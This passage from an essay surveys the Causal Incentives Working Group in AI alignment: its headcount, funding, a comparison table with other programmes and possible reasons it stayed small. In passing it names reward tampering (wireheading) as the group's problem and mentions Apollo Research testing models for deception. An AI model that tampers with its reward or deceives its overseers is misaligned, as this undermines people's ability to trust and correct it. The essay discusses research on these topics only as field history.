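*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, estimated that about three people worked in the causal group at the Future of Humanity Institute. That figure leaves out the people at DeepMind and other universities. The overview described the group's problem as "Agent incentives / wireheading (?)", wireheading being another word for reward tampering. The question mark suggests that even an interested observer wasn't sure what the group was for.

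*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which began an annual series of surveys in 2023, was meant to help people decide where to put resources. Around that time, a member of the working group estimated that it had four to eight full-time researchers, depending on how one counted the "small-to-medium slices of time" that doctoral students gave it. The group's slides listed thirteen names, which would fit that estimate if most of the people listed also had other projects.

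*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated the group's size at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time researchers as one. It placed the group under "Understanding agency" and listed its funders as DeepMind, EA Funds and Manifund. EA Funds and Manifund distribute charitable donations, often as small grants. The survey doesn't give the amounts or recipients, and describes the publicly announced funding only as "Some tacitly" from DeepMind.

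The same survey allows a comparison with other groups. The first four rows below list theoretical programmes. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems, and Apollo Research tests models for deception.

| Research programme | Full-time equivalents, 2024 | Publicly announced funding, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal models of agents | 1–10 | No figure |
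| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents) | 3 | $123,000 |
| Shard theory (agents as collections of competing influences) | 1–10 | Over $581,000 |
| ARC Theory (formal explanations of neural networks) | 1–10 | $1.7 million |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 10–50 | $1.3 million |
| Apollo Research | 10–50 | $4.9 million |

The survey gives no opinion on whether the causal work was promising. It lists its critiques as "not found", although Carey and Dalcy had both published criticisms online. For shard theory, it lists eight critics. This may be a sign that the causal work attracted less attention, but several other theoretical programmes had no listed critics either.

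The group no longer had its own entry in Arb Research's 2025 review. Arb named it among Google DeepMind's safety teams without estimating its size, and none of the group's papers from that year were among the fourteen listed for the company. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and warn that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against its relevance. The group's ideas may appear elsewhere in the review. It lists "Bellot" first among critics of aligning models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs, which probably refers to the paper on the limits of predicting agents from behaviour.

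According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. If so, the group made up perhaps 1% or 2% of the field in 2023. These totals are rough and depend on what counts as safety research. Arb Research thought that more than 500 people "in some sense" worked on adjusting models' outputs alone. If both counts used the same definition, that would leave fewer than 100 people for everything else.

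### Explanations for the size

No member of the group has publicly explained why it stayed small. Its size was normal for a theoretical programme, so part of the reason is whatever keeps such programmes small. But the field of technical AI safety roughly doubled in three years, while the group listed thirteen people in both 2023 and 2024. By 2026, most of its best-known students had left for other work.

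The best-supported explanation for the group's small size is that it depended on a couple of lab employees and on students who would graduate. Everitt co-wrote nearly all of the papers on the website and could work closely with only so many people at once. New students might replace those who left, but each would need to learn the subject before contributing much, so the group could recruit steadily without growing.

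The Causal Incentives Working Group tried to recruit new collaborators. Its website described "a friendly community with a promising research direction", and the tutorial, the blog sequence and the mentoring at MATS also helped newcomers get involved. But the website advertised no jobs or fellowships, so anyone who joined needed a salary or scholarship from elsewhere. There is no sign that the members tried to build an organisation that could employ collaborators.

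More money might have kept some graduates working on the subject, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the group large. ARC Theory had $1.7 million in announced funding and still had only 1 to 10 people. Theoretical programmes may have trouble finding enough suitable people even when they can pay them.

A shortage of people with causal training could be a particular problem for a group that needs people who know both causality and AI safety. *Causal Machine Learning* points out that causal methods rely on assumptions that are unfamiliar to much of machine learning and often impossible to test. However, Fornasiere joined from algebraic logic, so newcomers could learn what they needed. A neighbouring causal programme was also larger, and if it found more people with causal training, a shortage of them can't fully explain the group's size. Arb Research estimated that 10 to 30 full-time equivalents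 worked on that programme, "causal abstractions", which involves checking whether a neural network carries out the same steps as a simpler causal model.

The difference may be that causal abstractions can be tested directly on language models. The group also faced strong competition for researchers from work on these models. In 2025, according to Arb Research, the equivalent of 50 to 100 people worked full-time on sparse coding alone, a way of breaking a model's activations into recognisable concepts, and more than 100 worked on testing models' abilities. Several former members moved towards this kind of work, including Ward, who now studies models trained to misbehave. But the group kept thirteen names on its list through 2024, when language models already dominated the field. Competition probably affected where students went after their degrees more than whether they joined the group.

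Weak practical demand is harder to separate from competition, since the same employers that wanted experiments on language models were not asking for influence diagrams. Carey's "handful" of experiments supports weak demand as an explanation, as does Google DeepMind's shift towards work it could use in its products. However, the group's small size could also have caused the low demand. With the equivalent of only four to eight full-time researchers, and many members writing theses, the group had little time to build further tools or help companies apply the methods.

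The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute is the weakest explanation for the group's small size, because Carey's fellowship ended in 2022 and the group continued for at least two more years. The institute did matter at the beginning. Carey thanks Nick Bostrom for "an intellectual sanctuary at Oxford" before his doctorate, and the 2022 overview listed three people there. The closure may also have removed one of the few places where a graduate could have been paid to continue this sort of theory.

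The period after the students left also suggests that the two lab employees were important. Everitt and Richens kept the research going, while none of the organisations that hired the former students is known to have started a programme on causal incentives.
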